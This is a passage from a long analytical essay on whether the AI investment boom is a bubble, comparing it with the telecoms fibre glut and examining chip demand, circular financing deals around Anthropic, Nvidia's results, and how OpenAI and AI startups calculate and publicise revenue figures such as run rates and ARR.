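Most of the fibre sat idle at first. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) gave an estimate that 95% of it was "dark", or carrying no signal. That figure exaggerates the waste, because companies had laid spare strands on purpose to avoid digging up the same street twice, and a strand is cheap next to the electronics that make it work. Laser Focus World, an industry magazine, makes this point but also cites an estimate that traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the internet backbone's full capacity.

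The glut lowered prices for customers. In 1999 a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls at once cost $12 million, the phone company IDT told Deseret News. By the middle of 2001 it cost $1.8 million. The 85% fall helped ruin the companies that owned the lines, but it benefited anyone starting a business that needed to move a lot of data.

Transatlantic cables give a rough measure of how long the extra capacity lasted. Companies laid ten cables worth $10 billion across the North Atlantic between 1998 and 2003, according to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*. The next one, Hibernia Express, opened in September 2015, and Marine Technology News' *Hibernia Express Ready for Service* (2015) calls it the first in over 12 years. Telecom Ramblings' *Hibernia Express Launches, Ends Industry-wide Transatlantic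 Drought* adds that the glut had made new cables very hard to fund. The evidence for cables on land is thinner. A contributor to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, repeats a common claim that the fibre took at least a decade to use up, which is hearsay but fits the Atlantic dates.

Bezos was right that people reused the cable, but they took more than ten years to do it. A strand laid in 1999 still worked in 2015, and newer equipment at each end let it carry far more than its builders had planned. AI chips lose their value much sooner. The buildings and their power connections should last longer, so the comparison with fibre holds for only part of a data centre. For the public to get much out of the chips, someone would have to use them soon after a crash, presumably at very low prices. Risher's "long, long life" for the models also seems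 doubtful, since each generation has quickly made the last one obsolete, though what researchers learn by building them may last longer.

Bezos's distinction between industrial and financial bubbles also depends on who lent the money. IEEE ComSoc's *Amazon’s Jeff Bezos at Italian Tech Week*, a post on an engineering society's blog, reported that companies were funding a growing share of their AI construction with debt. Oracle had to raise its capital expenditure by almost $100 billion over two years to build data centres for OpenAI, and KeyBanc analysts thought it might need to borrow $25 billion a year for four years. Its debt was already about 4.5 times its equity (roughly what would be left for shareholders after the company paid its debts), while Microsoft's debt was a third of its equity. If the data centres disappoint, Microsoft's shareholders would bear most of its losses, but Oracle's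 lenders could lose money too, and an industrial bubble would then start to have some of the effects of a banking one.

The same post quotes Ian Harnett, who argued in the Financial Times that a bust "may hold the key to the positive long-run potential of AI". Bezos thought only that the benefits would survive a crash, whereas Harnett thought the crash might help bring them about. The fall in bandwidth prices is good evidence that this can happen.

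But low prices for users don't make the construction worthwhile. Demand for bandwidth grew fourfold, so a network a small fraction of the size would have served everyone just as well for years, and the rest of the money could have been spent on something else. Bezos would probably reply that nobody can know the right size in advance. That is a fair answer for drugs, where most candidates fail for reasons nobody foresaw, but a weaker one for fibre, because the growth rates had been published.

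### More demand than supply

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, did not think there was a bubble and expected years of growth, "if not decades". He would speak only for Microsoft about the short term, and said it had "more demand than supply". Ami Badani of Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia licenses, told Edwards that nobody could make chips fast enough and that demand for them was "insatiable". Nicolas Sauvage, who runs the investment firm TDK Ventures, said he was watching for supply to overtake demand but had not seen it happen. Chadwick of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, told CNBC that "demand is definitely there".

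A shortage is good evidence against overbuilding. A company that has built too much has idle equipment, so it cuts its prices and stops ordering more. All of this had happened at telecoms companies by 2001. If customers are using every chip as soon as it is installed, companies have not built too much yet.

These executives all stood to gain from the boom, but a large buyer later described the same shortage. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that computing power bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In a glut, short-term computing power would cost less, because owners of idle chips would discount it. Anthropic had some reason to stress the cost because it was explaining a loss, but companies face legal penalties for misstatements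 in such filings. The shortage was therefore probably real a year after Lisbon.

It still doesn't settle whether there was a bubble. In February 2002, after the telecoms crash, Nancee Ruzicka of the research firm Yankee Group told the Berkeley Daily Planet that there was "not enough lit capacity to meet the demand". The same article cited a Merrill Lynch figure that less than 9% of the world's fibre was in use. Both could be true, because a route can be short of working equipment and still have plenty of unused fibre. Odlyzko lists "insatiable demand for bandwidth", which is almost Badani's phrase, among the most destructive myths of that boom. The similarity proves nothing about chips, which were scarce, but people in the telecoms industry were just as sure about demand for bandwidth.

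Demand also depends on price. Suppose an AI company spends $2 on computing to do a job and charges $1 for it. Customers will order more jobs than they would at $2, the company will need more chips, and the chipmaker will see a shortage. If the company raises its price to $2.50 to make a profit, some customers will leave, and the shortage may end. Chambers of Mozilla had this kind of below-cost pricing in mind when she complained about AI browsers running at a massive loss.

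Sauvage told Edwards that any of the big AI companies "could decide to turn the revenue tap on" and that nobody was yet challenging them to do it. But a company that raises prices alone will lose customers to its competitors, and prices have fallen since then. According to Nolan, Anthropic's filing says that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

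A company that buys chips with its investors' money will keep ordering for as long as the investors keep paying. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*, so its costs were about $2.80 for every dollar of revenue. Its orders for computing power are therefore better evidence of investors' confidence than of what customers will pay for.

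By contrast, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, had said that the current boom differed from the dot-com one because its leading companies made profits (Kahn, 2025, *AI bubble talk grips the market*). Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are profitable and can buy chips with what they earn from software and advertising, so they are much less likely than a startup to run out of money. But a profitable company can still waste its profits. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said he would rather "misspend a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence.

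### How a supplier finances its own customer

The contracts that Anthropic filed ahead of its stock-market listing include a large example of circular financing, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes. Broadcom is a chip company, and a note is a written promise to repay a loan. In outline, the deal works like this:

1. Anthropic rents AI chips, which it needs to train its models and serve its customers.
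2. Broadcom's notes, worth $42 billion, pay the rent, so Anthropic doesn't have to find the cash when the rent falls due.
3. The notes carry 9% interest. Anthropic doesn't pay this in cash either. The interest joins the debt and then earns interest itself.
4. Anthropic repays the debt later, from what its customers have paid by then or from money it raises elsewhere.

If Anthropic owed the full $42 billion from the start and interest compounded annually at 9%, the debt after *t* years would be 42 × 1.09ᵗ billion dollars, or about $65 billion after five years and $99 billion after ten. The actual debt should grow more slowly at first because the rent comes due gradually.

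Anthropic uses the chips in this deal, so the demand is real, as it is when carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars. But a cash order would show that Anthropic had the money and preferred the chips to anything else it could buy, whereas an order on credit shows that Broadcom believes Anthropic will have the money one day. If Anthropic's sales disappoint, Broadcom could lose both a large customer and the loan. The 9% rate suggests that Broadcom has considered this risk, since a supplier that only wanted to make its order book look better would have lent at a lower rate.

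Google, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns part of it, has protected itself in another way. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic would then receive some of that money only if it earned enough from customers, which makes the arrangement less circular but could leave Anthropic short of funds just when its sales were weak.

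Outsiders find it hard to add up all these deals. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and companies that host its computers. Anthropic and its partner named each other in only four: those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Ghodsi's prediction that circular financing would get much worse is difficult to test because nobody outside the companies knows the total.

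### Orders and sales a year later

Nvidia's quarterly revenue has doubled since the Lisbon interviews. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for 93% of revenue. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

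Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, is as informative as its sales. A company facing a glut has to cut its prices, which shrinks its margin. Nvidia's margin rose slightly over the year, from 73.4% to 74.8%, while its sales doubled. Ben Harburg of Novo Capital had told CNBC that the industry was starting to realise it needed fewer chips, less capital and less energy than it had planned, but buyers did not act that way over the next twelve months.

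The mix of buyers is changing. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, splits the data centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from everyone else. Sales to everyone else had nearly tripled in a year, which implies that sales to the hyperscalers rose by about 70%. Powell's argument about profitable companies applies well to the hyperscalers. The other group includes both ordinary businesses and AI cloud companies, which often borrow to buy chips that they rent out, so these figures don't show how much of the fastest growth depends on debt. Nvidia itself is counting on more growth, having raised its commitments for future supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion.

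Nvidia's results show that companies are buying chips, but Anthropic's are more useful for judging whether anyone is paying for what the chips do. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures in Fortune (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan gives the details of the last two quarters.

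| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, but also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin still fell, even though it excludes those charges and share-based pay. The net loss of $23.3 billion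 is much less serious than it sounds, because most of it is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

These accounts are the best available answer to the charge that AI companies only pass investors' money on to chipmakers. The charge was fair in the first half of 2025, when, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, so its customers were covering those costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's losses show that customers don't cover costs across the whole industry, and some of Anthropic's customers are startups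 that pay their own bills with investors' money.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. Zinner notes that Anthropic must pay some of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Its computing costs fell relative to revenue because sales grew faster than the capacity it had booked in advance, and they would rise just as quickly if sales fell behind. The fibre companies got into trouble in the same way, by committing to spending that relied on a growth rate, though Anthropic at least starts from a year in which its sales grew twelvefold.

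### Are businesses adopting AI?

Kutylowski told CNBC that businesses were interested in AI but struggling to adopt it. Fontaine of IBM gave Edwards a seemingly different account, saying that adoption among large companies had gone from "say, 26% now to 43%" over a few months. She gave no source, sample size or definition of adoption. Adoption could mean that a few employees use a chatbot, or that a company has rebuilt a department around AI. A rise of 17 percentage points in a few months is plausible under the first definition but hard to believe under the second.

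A survey that IBM published two weeks before Web Summit at least has a known sample. Kahn reports that IBM asked 3,500 senior executives in ten countries across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and that two thirds of them said AI had brought "significant productivity gains". The share was 72% in finance and 84% in Saudi Arabia. If only 43% of companies had adopted AI, which is Fontaine's figure, two thirds could not already be gaining from it, so the two figures must cover different companies or use different definitions. The survey also measured executives' opinions rather than productivity, and IBM sells AI systems. A survey that included small shops and building firms would probably give lower figures.

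IBM found that 92% of the same executives expected AI agents to earn back their cost within two years. Kahn saw this as a possible sign that the technology was advancing faster than its use, because many technology leaders had already declared 2025 the year of the agent.

People who sell AI to large companies mostly sided with Kutylowski. Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet, said at the conference Kahn attended that companies were adopting AI far more slowly than it was improving, because they had to rethink every process to get the most from it. Ghodsi of Databricks described more specific obstacles, which Fortune (2025) reported that December. He said companies were afraid of hackers, their lawyers were scrutinising every model and regulation, and forty years of buying software from different vendors had left their data in "an absolute mess". Databricks makes money by fixing that last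 problem, so Ghodsi may have emphasised it. Renbarger and colleagues heard much the same in San Francisco, and concluded that business customers would move from experiments to serious spending only once agents were reliable enough for critical work.

Slow adoption and fast-growing sales are compatible because the adoption rate measures how many companies use AI, not how much they spend. A few thousand companies that give agents to every programmer can outspend a million companies that each buy a few chatbot subscriptions. Anthropic's twelvefold growth therefore doesn't show that Kutylowski was wrong about the typical business. It could mean that most potential customers have yet to buy, as Smith would expect, or that heavy spending by the keenest customers has made up for weak demand from everyone else.

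## Whether reported AI revenue reflects lasting sales

Anthropic's sales figures come from a securities filing, so accounting rules limit what it can count. Most AI companies are private and publish much less. They choose how to calculate the sales figures they announce, and that choice can multiply the result several times without anyone lying. This makes Avoyan's complaint about "vibe revenue" hard to test from announcements alone.

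### Four measures of one startup

Startups and their investors mostly use four measures:

- Recognised revenue is what a company has earned by delivering its product over some period. Accounting rules govern it. If a customer pays for a year in advance, the company recognises a twelfth of the money each month.
- Annual recurring revenue (ARR) counts only what a company expects its customers to renew.
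- Contracted revenue not yet earned is what customers have signed up to pay for services that the company still has to deliver.
- The annualised run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year.

Suppose a startup sells software that answers customers' emails. It made its first sale in January and adds up its sales on 31 December. Ten large companies are trying the product in three-month pilots that began on 1 November, each paying $20,000 a month. The startup also has 5,000 small business customers, which each pay $20 a month and can cancel at any time. Their number grew over the year, and they paid $600,000 in total. A bank has signed a one-year contract for $1.2 million, which starts in March.

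| Measure on 31 December | Pilots | Monthly subscribers | Bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue for the year | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | $0 | $1.0 million |
| ARR, counting only subscriptions already running | $0 | $1.2 million | $0 | $1.2 million |
| Contracted revenue not yet earned | $0.2 million | $0 | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Annualised run rate, from December's revenue | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $0 | $3.6 million |

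A founder could report a higher figure than any of these. Adding the bank's contract doubles the ARR to $2.4 million, and counting the pilots as permanent customers raises it to $4.8 million, nearly five times what the startup earned. Garfinkle objected to startups counting pilots. People were still arguing about counting contracts like the bank's a year after Lisbon, when Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reported that founders and investors were asking whether startups clearly separated active business from contracts that had not yet produced sales.

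The best measure is the one that comes closest to future sales, and here that depends mainly on the pilots. Suppose the startup finds no new customers next year and 5% of its subscribers cancel each month. The subscribers then pay

$100,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹²) ≈ $870,000.

The bank pays $1 million from March to December, and the pilots bring in a last $200,000 in January. These bring the year's total to about $2.1 million if every pilot customer leaves. Each one that stays adds $220,000, so the total is about $4.3 million if all ten stay. The run rate of $3.6 million is right if seven stay. The strict ARR is too low in every case, mainly because it leaves out the bank. None of the four measures is clearly the honest one to report, but an investor who sees only the run rate can't tell that two thirds of it depends on ten customers who haven't yet decided whether to stay.

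The abbreviation "ARR" makes it harder to tell whether reported revenue will last, because it has two meanings. Maddox (2026), in *ARR” stands for “Fraud*, an essay on a personal site, points out that it long meant annual recurring revenue, which is hard to fake because it rests on contracts. Startups then began using it for "annualized run-rate revenue". Maddox thinks they did so on purpose, which is hard to prove, but the confusion has spread to the press. In April 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's advertising pilot had generated $100 million in "annual recurring revenue" in under two months. Advertisers can stop buying advertisements when they want, so the figure was almost certainly a run rate.

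Companies in the same industry calculate run rates differently. Anthropic scaled up the previous 28 days of usage fees and added its monthly subscriptions, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar method at OpenAI, which combines subscription income with a yearly projection of usage. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Fortune.

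Zitron, who sells a newsletter about the AI bubble, objects to scaling up usage fees at all because nobody has promised to pay them again. That goes too far, since a power company can forecast its sales quite well even though households don't promise to use electricity next month. But a programmer can often switch to another AI model by changing a setting, which is easier than changing a household's electricity supply.

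### Gross and net revenue at OpenAI

On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that a figure of $68 billion had circulated widely since August. An anonymous source said the higher figure was gross revenue, which included the full value of sales by OpenAI's partners, and the lower one was net.

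AI companies sell partly through cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a customer buys $100 of AI from a cloud company that keeps $20, the AI company receives $80. It can record gross revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, or net revenue of $80. Its profit is the same either way, but using the gross figure makes its valuation a lower multiple of revenue.

Under accounting rules, a company that controls the service until the customer receives it is the "principal" and records the full price. Otherwise it records only its own share. Anthropic treats itself as the principal and OpenAI does not, so investors comparing the two had a good reason to convert one company's figures to the other's method. The source said the $68 billion figure came from such a conversion.

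Converting between gross and net revenue changes OpenAI's figure much more than Anthropic's. Zitron, citing Reuters, writes that Google and Amazon made 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept 16% of the proceeds from those sales. Switching Anthropic to net revenue would therefore reduce its figure by about 7.5% (0.47 × 0.16). Switching OpenAI from net to gross added about 40%.

By late September, Axios was reporting a gross figure of nearly $70 billion, about $20 billion more than investors heard soon afterwards. Such a large difference suggests that OpenAI's partners keep most of what they take in. Zitron gives Microsoft's cut as roughly 20%, but if partners kept only 20% of their sales, a $20 billion difference would require $100 billion of partner sales, more than OpenAI's whole gross figure. If they kept 80% and passed on 20%, $25 billion would be enough. The 20% Zitron mentions may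 be a different payment, perhaps a share of what OpenAI sells directly.

OpenAI's reported revenue is consistent with the lower run rate of about $50 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* says OpenAI told investors that third-quarter revenue had risen by nearly 50% to $10 billion. Wheatley reports that OpenAI also claimed a 77% rise in its run rate over the same quarter. To end near $50 billion after that rise, the run rate must have started at about $28 billion. A steady climb between the two averages $39 billion a year, or $9.8 billion a quarter, which is very close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported. With the same growth, a net run rate of $70 billion at the end of September would have implied quarterly revenue of nearly $14 billion.

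The August figure fits less well. If net annualised revenue climbed at the same steady rate, it was only about $40 billion in mid-August, so a gross figure of $68 billion would mean an even wider gap between gross and net revenue. Gross sales would also have hardly grown over the next six weeks, while net sales rose by about $10 billion. Perhaps the August figure included something else, but outsiders can't tell without seeing OpenAI's calculations.

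According to the Financial Times passage that Zitron quotes, OpenAI described the $70 billion as a "net" figure when the newspaper asked about it in September. If so, journalists overlooking a technical distinction does not fully explain the public's mistake. Someone at OpenAI may have misunderstood the number or preferred to leave the larger figure uncorrected.

On the day of the report, the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Among the companies that supply OpenAI and its rivals, CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 5.5% and Nvidia 2.9%. Both indexes had opened lower before the report appeared, so the report doesn't account for the whole decline.

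The fall was not irrational, even though no customer had stopped paying OpenAI that day and its sales had not changed. Oracle and CoreWeave depend on OpenAI to pay large computing bills, and it can pay them only with the money left after partners take their share. Investors who had assumed $68 billion learned that OpenAI had about a quarter less to spend.

### A run rate from Cyber Monday

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. On 31 August, its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced an annualised run rate of $1 billion for the business. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate was $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that it had been $2 billion before the holiday shopping period and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30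 November.

iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), a report from an Argentine business site, adds that the figure came from a single day's sales. By its account Friar said so herself, and warned that Cyber Monday was exceptional and that it was too early to know whether the pace would last. EconoTimes doesn't mention a one-day basis, though it does question whether the pace would last.

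If iProUP is right, the calculation is easy to reverse. A run rate of $3 billion means sales of about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, since 8.2 × 365 ≈ 3,000. The earlier rate of $2 billion means about $5.5 million on an ordinary day. A year with 364 ordinary days and one Cyber Monday brings in

364 × $5.48 million + $8.22 million ≈ $2.003 billion.

The shopping day therefore added $1 billion to the run rate and less than $3 million to a year's sales. It shows that advertisers will pay more for ads on ChatGPT when people are shopping, but not that the new advertising business had grown by half in a month.

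An outside estimate is lower still. AdClarity, which tracks advertising, calculated that advertisers spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT in October, iProUP reports. At that rate, they would spend about $850 million a year, less than OpenAI claimed in August. AdClarity probably misses some of the spending, because ChatGPT sells advertisements in 89 markets and iProUP cautions that the estimate doesn't represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue. But the gap is wide, and OpenAI has not published the monthly advertising sales needed to resolve it.

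The choice of measure also affects whether OpenAI is meeting its plans. In April it told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, Axios reported. A run rate of $3 billion could put OpenAI "ahead" of that plan even if its revenue for the year were far below the forecast. If the business ran at $100 million a year until early April, $1 billion from then until the end of August, $2 billion through the autumn and $3 billion for all of December, its revenue for the year would be about $1.2 billion, less than half the forecast. The true total is probably lower, because this estimate uses the milestones without allowing for the time the business took to grow into each rate.

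Rumours about Anthropic involve the same trick. Zitron quotes a market newsletter which claimed that two run rates for July 2026 had circulated among investors. One multiplied the last 28 days' revenue by 13. The other multiplied the revenue of 31 July by 365, and the newsletter's author thought optimistic investors had invented it because the first showed growth slowing. The evidence is thin, as the author admits to not remembering the numbers, but the two methods would give different results. If revenue grows by 10% a month, revenue on the last day of a month is nearly 5% higher than the average of the 28 days before it. 31 July 2026 was also a Friday, so multiplying that day's revenue by 365 assumes that businesses use as much AI at weekends as on working days.

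### Two months without growth

Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. This was about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) instead describes the shortfall as quarterly performance "nearly 20%" below internal projections.

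In reply, OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business", that its advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. It said it was still "in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. In the quoted replies, OpenAI didn't dispute the $50 billion. The enterprise figure also doesn't cover the flat period, which began just as the third quarter ended.

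OpenAI had faced a similar story in the spring. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), Friar rejected concerns about missed targets and said the company was "beating our plan at the highest level". She also said that a young business was "not perfectly forecastable across every single metric". The company declined to disclose its revenue. Her account gained some support when revenue jumped in the third quarter, and the spring's slower growth did not turn out to be the start of a collapse.

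The sources for the November story blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on the poor reception of its new model, GPT-6.2, and said that existing customers had not increased their spending. Google and Amazon had also released models that users liked. A billing error may have reduced OpenAI's revenue too. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* quotes an OpenAI employee, Tibo Sottiaux, who wrote on 25 November that the company had "incorrectly discounted" use of the new model for most users. With the error fixed, subscribers would reach their usage limits 25% to 40% faster, and some might have to buy more. But the model came out on 17 November, so neither its reception nor the billing error can explain why revenue had been flat since the end of September.

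Price cuts are another possible cause. The caption to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". If a company lowers its prices by a third and customers use 50% more, its revenue stays the same. Demand would be growing well, but shareholders would gain little from it.

OpenAI's revenue also stayed flat at $50 billion rather than falling. Any customers who had bought only out of curiosity would have left, and OpenAI would have had to replace them to stay at that level. It may have done so, but the total doesn't show whether the same customers stayed or new ones replaced those who quit. The autumn does show that a run rate doesn't guarantee growth the following year, since OpenAI's had risen 77% in one quarter and then stopped rising.

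Landymore puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. With revenue of $10 billion, its costs were about $23.5 billion, or $2.35 for every dollar of sales, down from about $2.80 in the second quarter. But costs rose by $4.5 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so revenue growth has not yet begun to shrink the loss. Much of the spending goes on research and future models, so these figures don't prove that OpenAI sells today's products at a loss.

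### Trials and renewals at smaller startups

Avoyan was worried about smaller startups, which have less to report and face fewer questions from journalists. For them the best test of lasting sales is retention, the share of customers or their spending that remains after a given time. Small differences in the monthly retention rate have large effects. The table assumes that each month a startup wins new subscriptions worth $300,000 a month.

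| Revenue lost to cancellations each month | Share of today's revenue left after a year | Monthly revenue at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | $15 million |
| 5% | 54% | $6 million |
| 10% | 28% | $3 million |

Growth stops when cancellations equal new sales. A startup that adds $300,000 in monthly revenue each month but loses 10% of its existing revenue to cancellations stops growing at $3 million a month. With the same new sales, a startup that loses 2% can grow five times as large. Their sales graphs look alike early on, so an investor can mistake the first startup for the second and overpay.

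Genspark, an AI startup in California, illustrates how soon after launch startups quote such figures. *AI泡沫里的硅谷* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that Genspark's ARR passed $10 million nine days after it launched its product and $36 million after 45 days. At a yearly rate of $10 million, nine days bring in about $250,000. No monthly subscriber had faced a renewal by the ninth day, so the company could not know how much of this revenue would recur. Its ARR then grew to a reported $250 million by the end of March 2026. Initial curiosity alone doesn't explain that growth, but the total doesn't separate customers who stayed from new ones.

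极客公园 based the article on conversations in 2026 with investors, founders and engineers in Silicon Valley. They said large companies increasingly begin with a six-month trial instead of a three-year contract, and discuss renewal once they have seen results. Startups include these short orders in their pitches to investors, though nobody could say how many would become long contracts. The article names only a handful of people and gives no count of contracts, so it is evidence that the practice exists but only weakly indicates how common it is.

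Trials are so useful for raising money partly because a startup can report the revenue before customers decide whether to renew. A startup that sells twenty trials at $100,000 each will earn $2 million over six months and can report an annual run rate of $4 million. If a quarter of the customers renew on the same terms, it earns $2.5 million over the year. But if the founder raises money in the fourth month, investors commit before they can know how many customers will renew.

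Bryan Liu, an investment director at Alumni Ventures, said that many large companies were buying AI without having calculated its benefit, because chief executives needed it in their annual plans and purchasing departments had to start buying something. Such customers have less reason to renew than ones who found that the product saved money. The article supports Liu with a 2025 MIT report, according to which 95% of companies' generative AI projects had yet to produce a return. That figure doesn't measure renewals, because a company may keep paying for a product that has yet to produce a return, particularly if its chief executive has promised the board a plan for AI.

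Liu also gave the counterexample of some large companies that had closed entire call centres, replaced them with voice software from firms such as ElevenLabs, and signed contracts for six or seven years. A company that has dismissed its call-centre staff can't easily go back, which makes the supplier's revenue much safer. Liu considered sales to other AI startups risky, because they depended on someone else's funding, and sales to traditional industries steadier. Alumni Ventures makes money by investing in startups, so he had no financial incentive to criticise the whole field.

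Investors have to consider retention together with gross margin. Supplying traditional software to one more user costs very little, but an AI product uses computing power for every question, and startups usually pay a model company for it. Two startups that each have $10 million in yearly revenue and a $200 million valuation are both valued at 20 times revenue. If one has a gross margin of 75% and the other 25%, the first has $7.5 million left to cover all its other expenses and the second has $2.5 million. Investors are then paying about 27 times that remaining amount for the first startup and 80 times for the second.

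High retention is good evidence of lasting sales only when the price covers the cost of the service. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and the heaviest users consume $40 of computing. They renew because they are getting a bargain, so the startup's retention looks excellent even though it loses money on these customers. If it raises the price to $50, some of them will leave, and only then will it learn how much of its revenue it can keep at a price that covers its costs.

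### Loose measurement and fraud

Maddox calls the Cyber Monday figure fraud. He argues that once Tuesday's and Wednesday's sales were in, OpenAI had data showing that not every day would be like Monday, so anyone who quoted the $3 billion after that knew it was misleading. He compares it to Enron, the American energy company bankrupted by an accounting scandal in 2001. In his simplified example, Enron spends $300 million on a power plant, expects it to earn $20 million a year for 20 years, and books the whole $100 million profit at once. If it needs more profit, it raises the estimate to $25 million a year and books another $100 million.

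Enron's calculation and OpenAI's run rate both turn a guess about the future, chosen by the company, into a current figure. But Enron recorded its estimates as profit in its official accounts, where investors expected to find what it had earned. A run rate stays outside the accounts, and anyone who knows the term knows that it is a projection. Maddox concedes that OpenAI, unlike Enron, had to use an actual day's sales.

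Securities fraud in American law generally requires a false or misleading statement on a matter important to investors, made knowingly or recklessly. A true figure can mislead if the speaker leaves out how exceptional it was. By iProUP's account Friar did not leave it out. She gave the basis and the warning, which makes fraud a poor description of that statement. A social media post that Maddox reproduces claims that OpenAI had earlier given the figure to the Wall Street Journal, and if it had done so without the explanation, the criticism would be fairer. The statement in September that $70 billion was a net figure seems more serious to me than

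 the Cyber Monday figure, because the word "net" was either right or wrong. Even so, a wrong answer to a journalist doesn't establish intent, and OpenAI gave prospective investors the lower number.

Builder.ai is a much clearer example of reported sales that didn't exist. The London company sold AI-assisted app development, had Microsoft among its investors, and entered insolvency in May 2025. According to press reports at the time, it had put its 2024 sales at about $220 million, and a later review cut them to about $55 million. Reports also alleged that Builder.ai and an Indian company had billed each other for similar amounts to make sales look larger, which the Indian company denied. If two companies bill each other $10 million for little of value, each can report $10 million of revenue without gaining a real customer.

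The size of the gap between two revenue figures does not show whether a company invented sales. Builder.ai's first figure was four times its second, but the hypothetical email startup could quote figures nearly five times apart even though all its customers were real. An investor can correct for loose measurement by asking which customers are on a trial and when the contracts start. Those questions do not expose invented sales, because the company can invent the answers too. To find invented sales, an auditor has to check bank records and telephone customers.

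### When a run rate is informative

Run rates are a reasonable way to describe a company that is growing too fast for last year's accounts to be much help. If revenue grows by 10% a month, the past twelve months' revenue is only about 7.5 times the latest month's, while the run rate is 12 times. If the growth continues, revenue over the next twelve months will be 23.5 times the latest month's. An investor who relied on the past year's revenue would badly underestimate the company, and even the run rate would be only about half of the next year's revenue.

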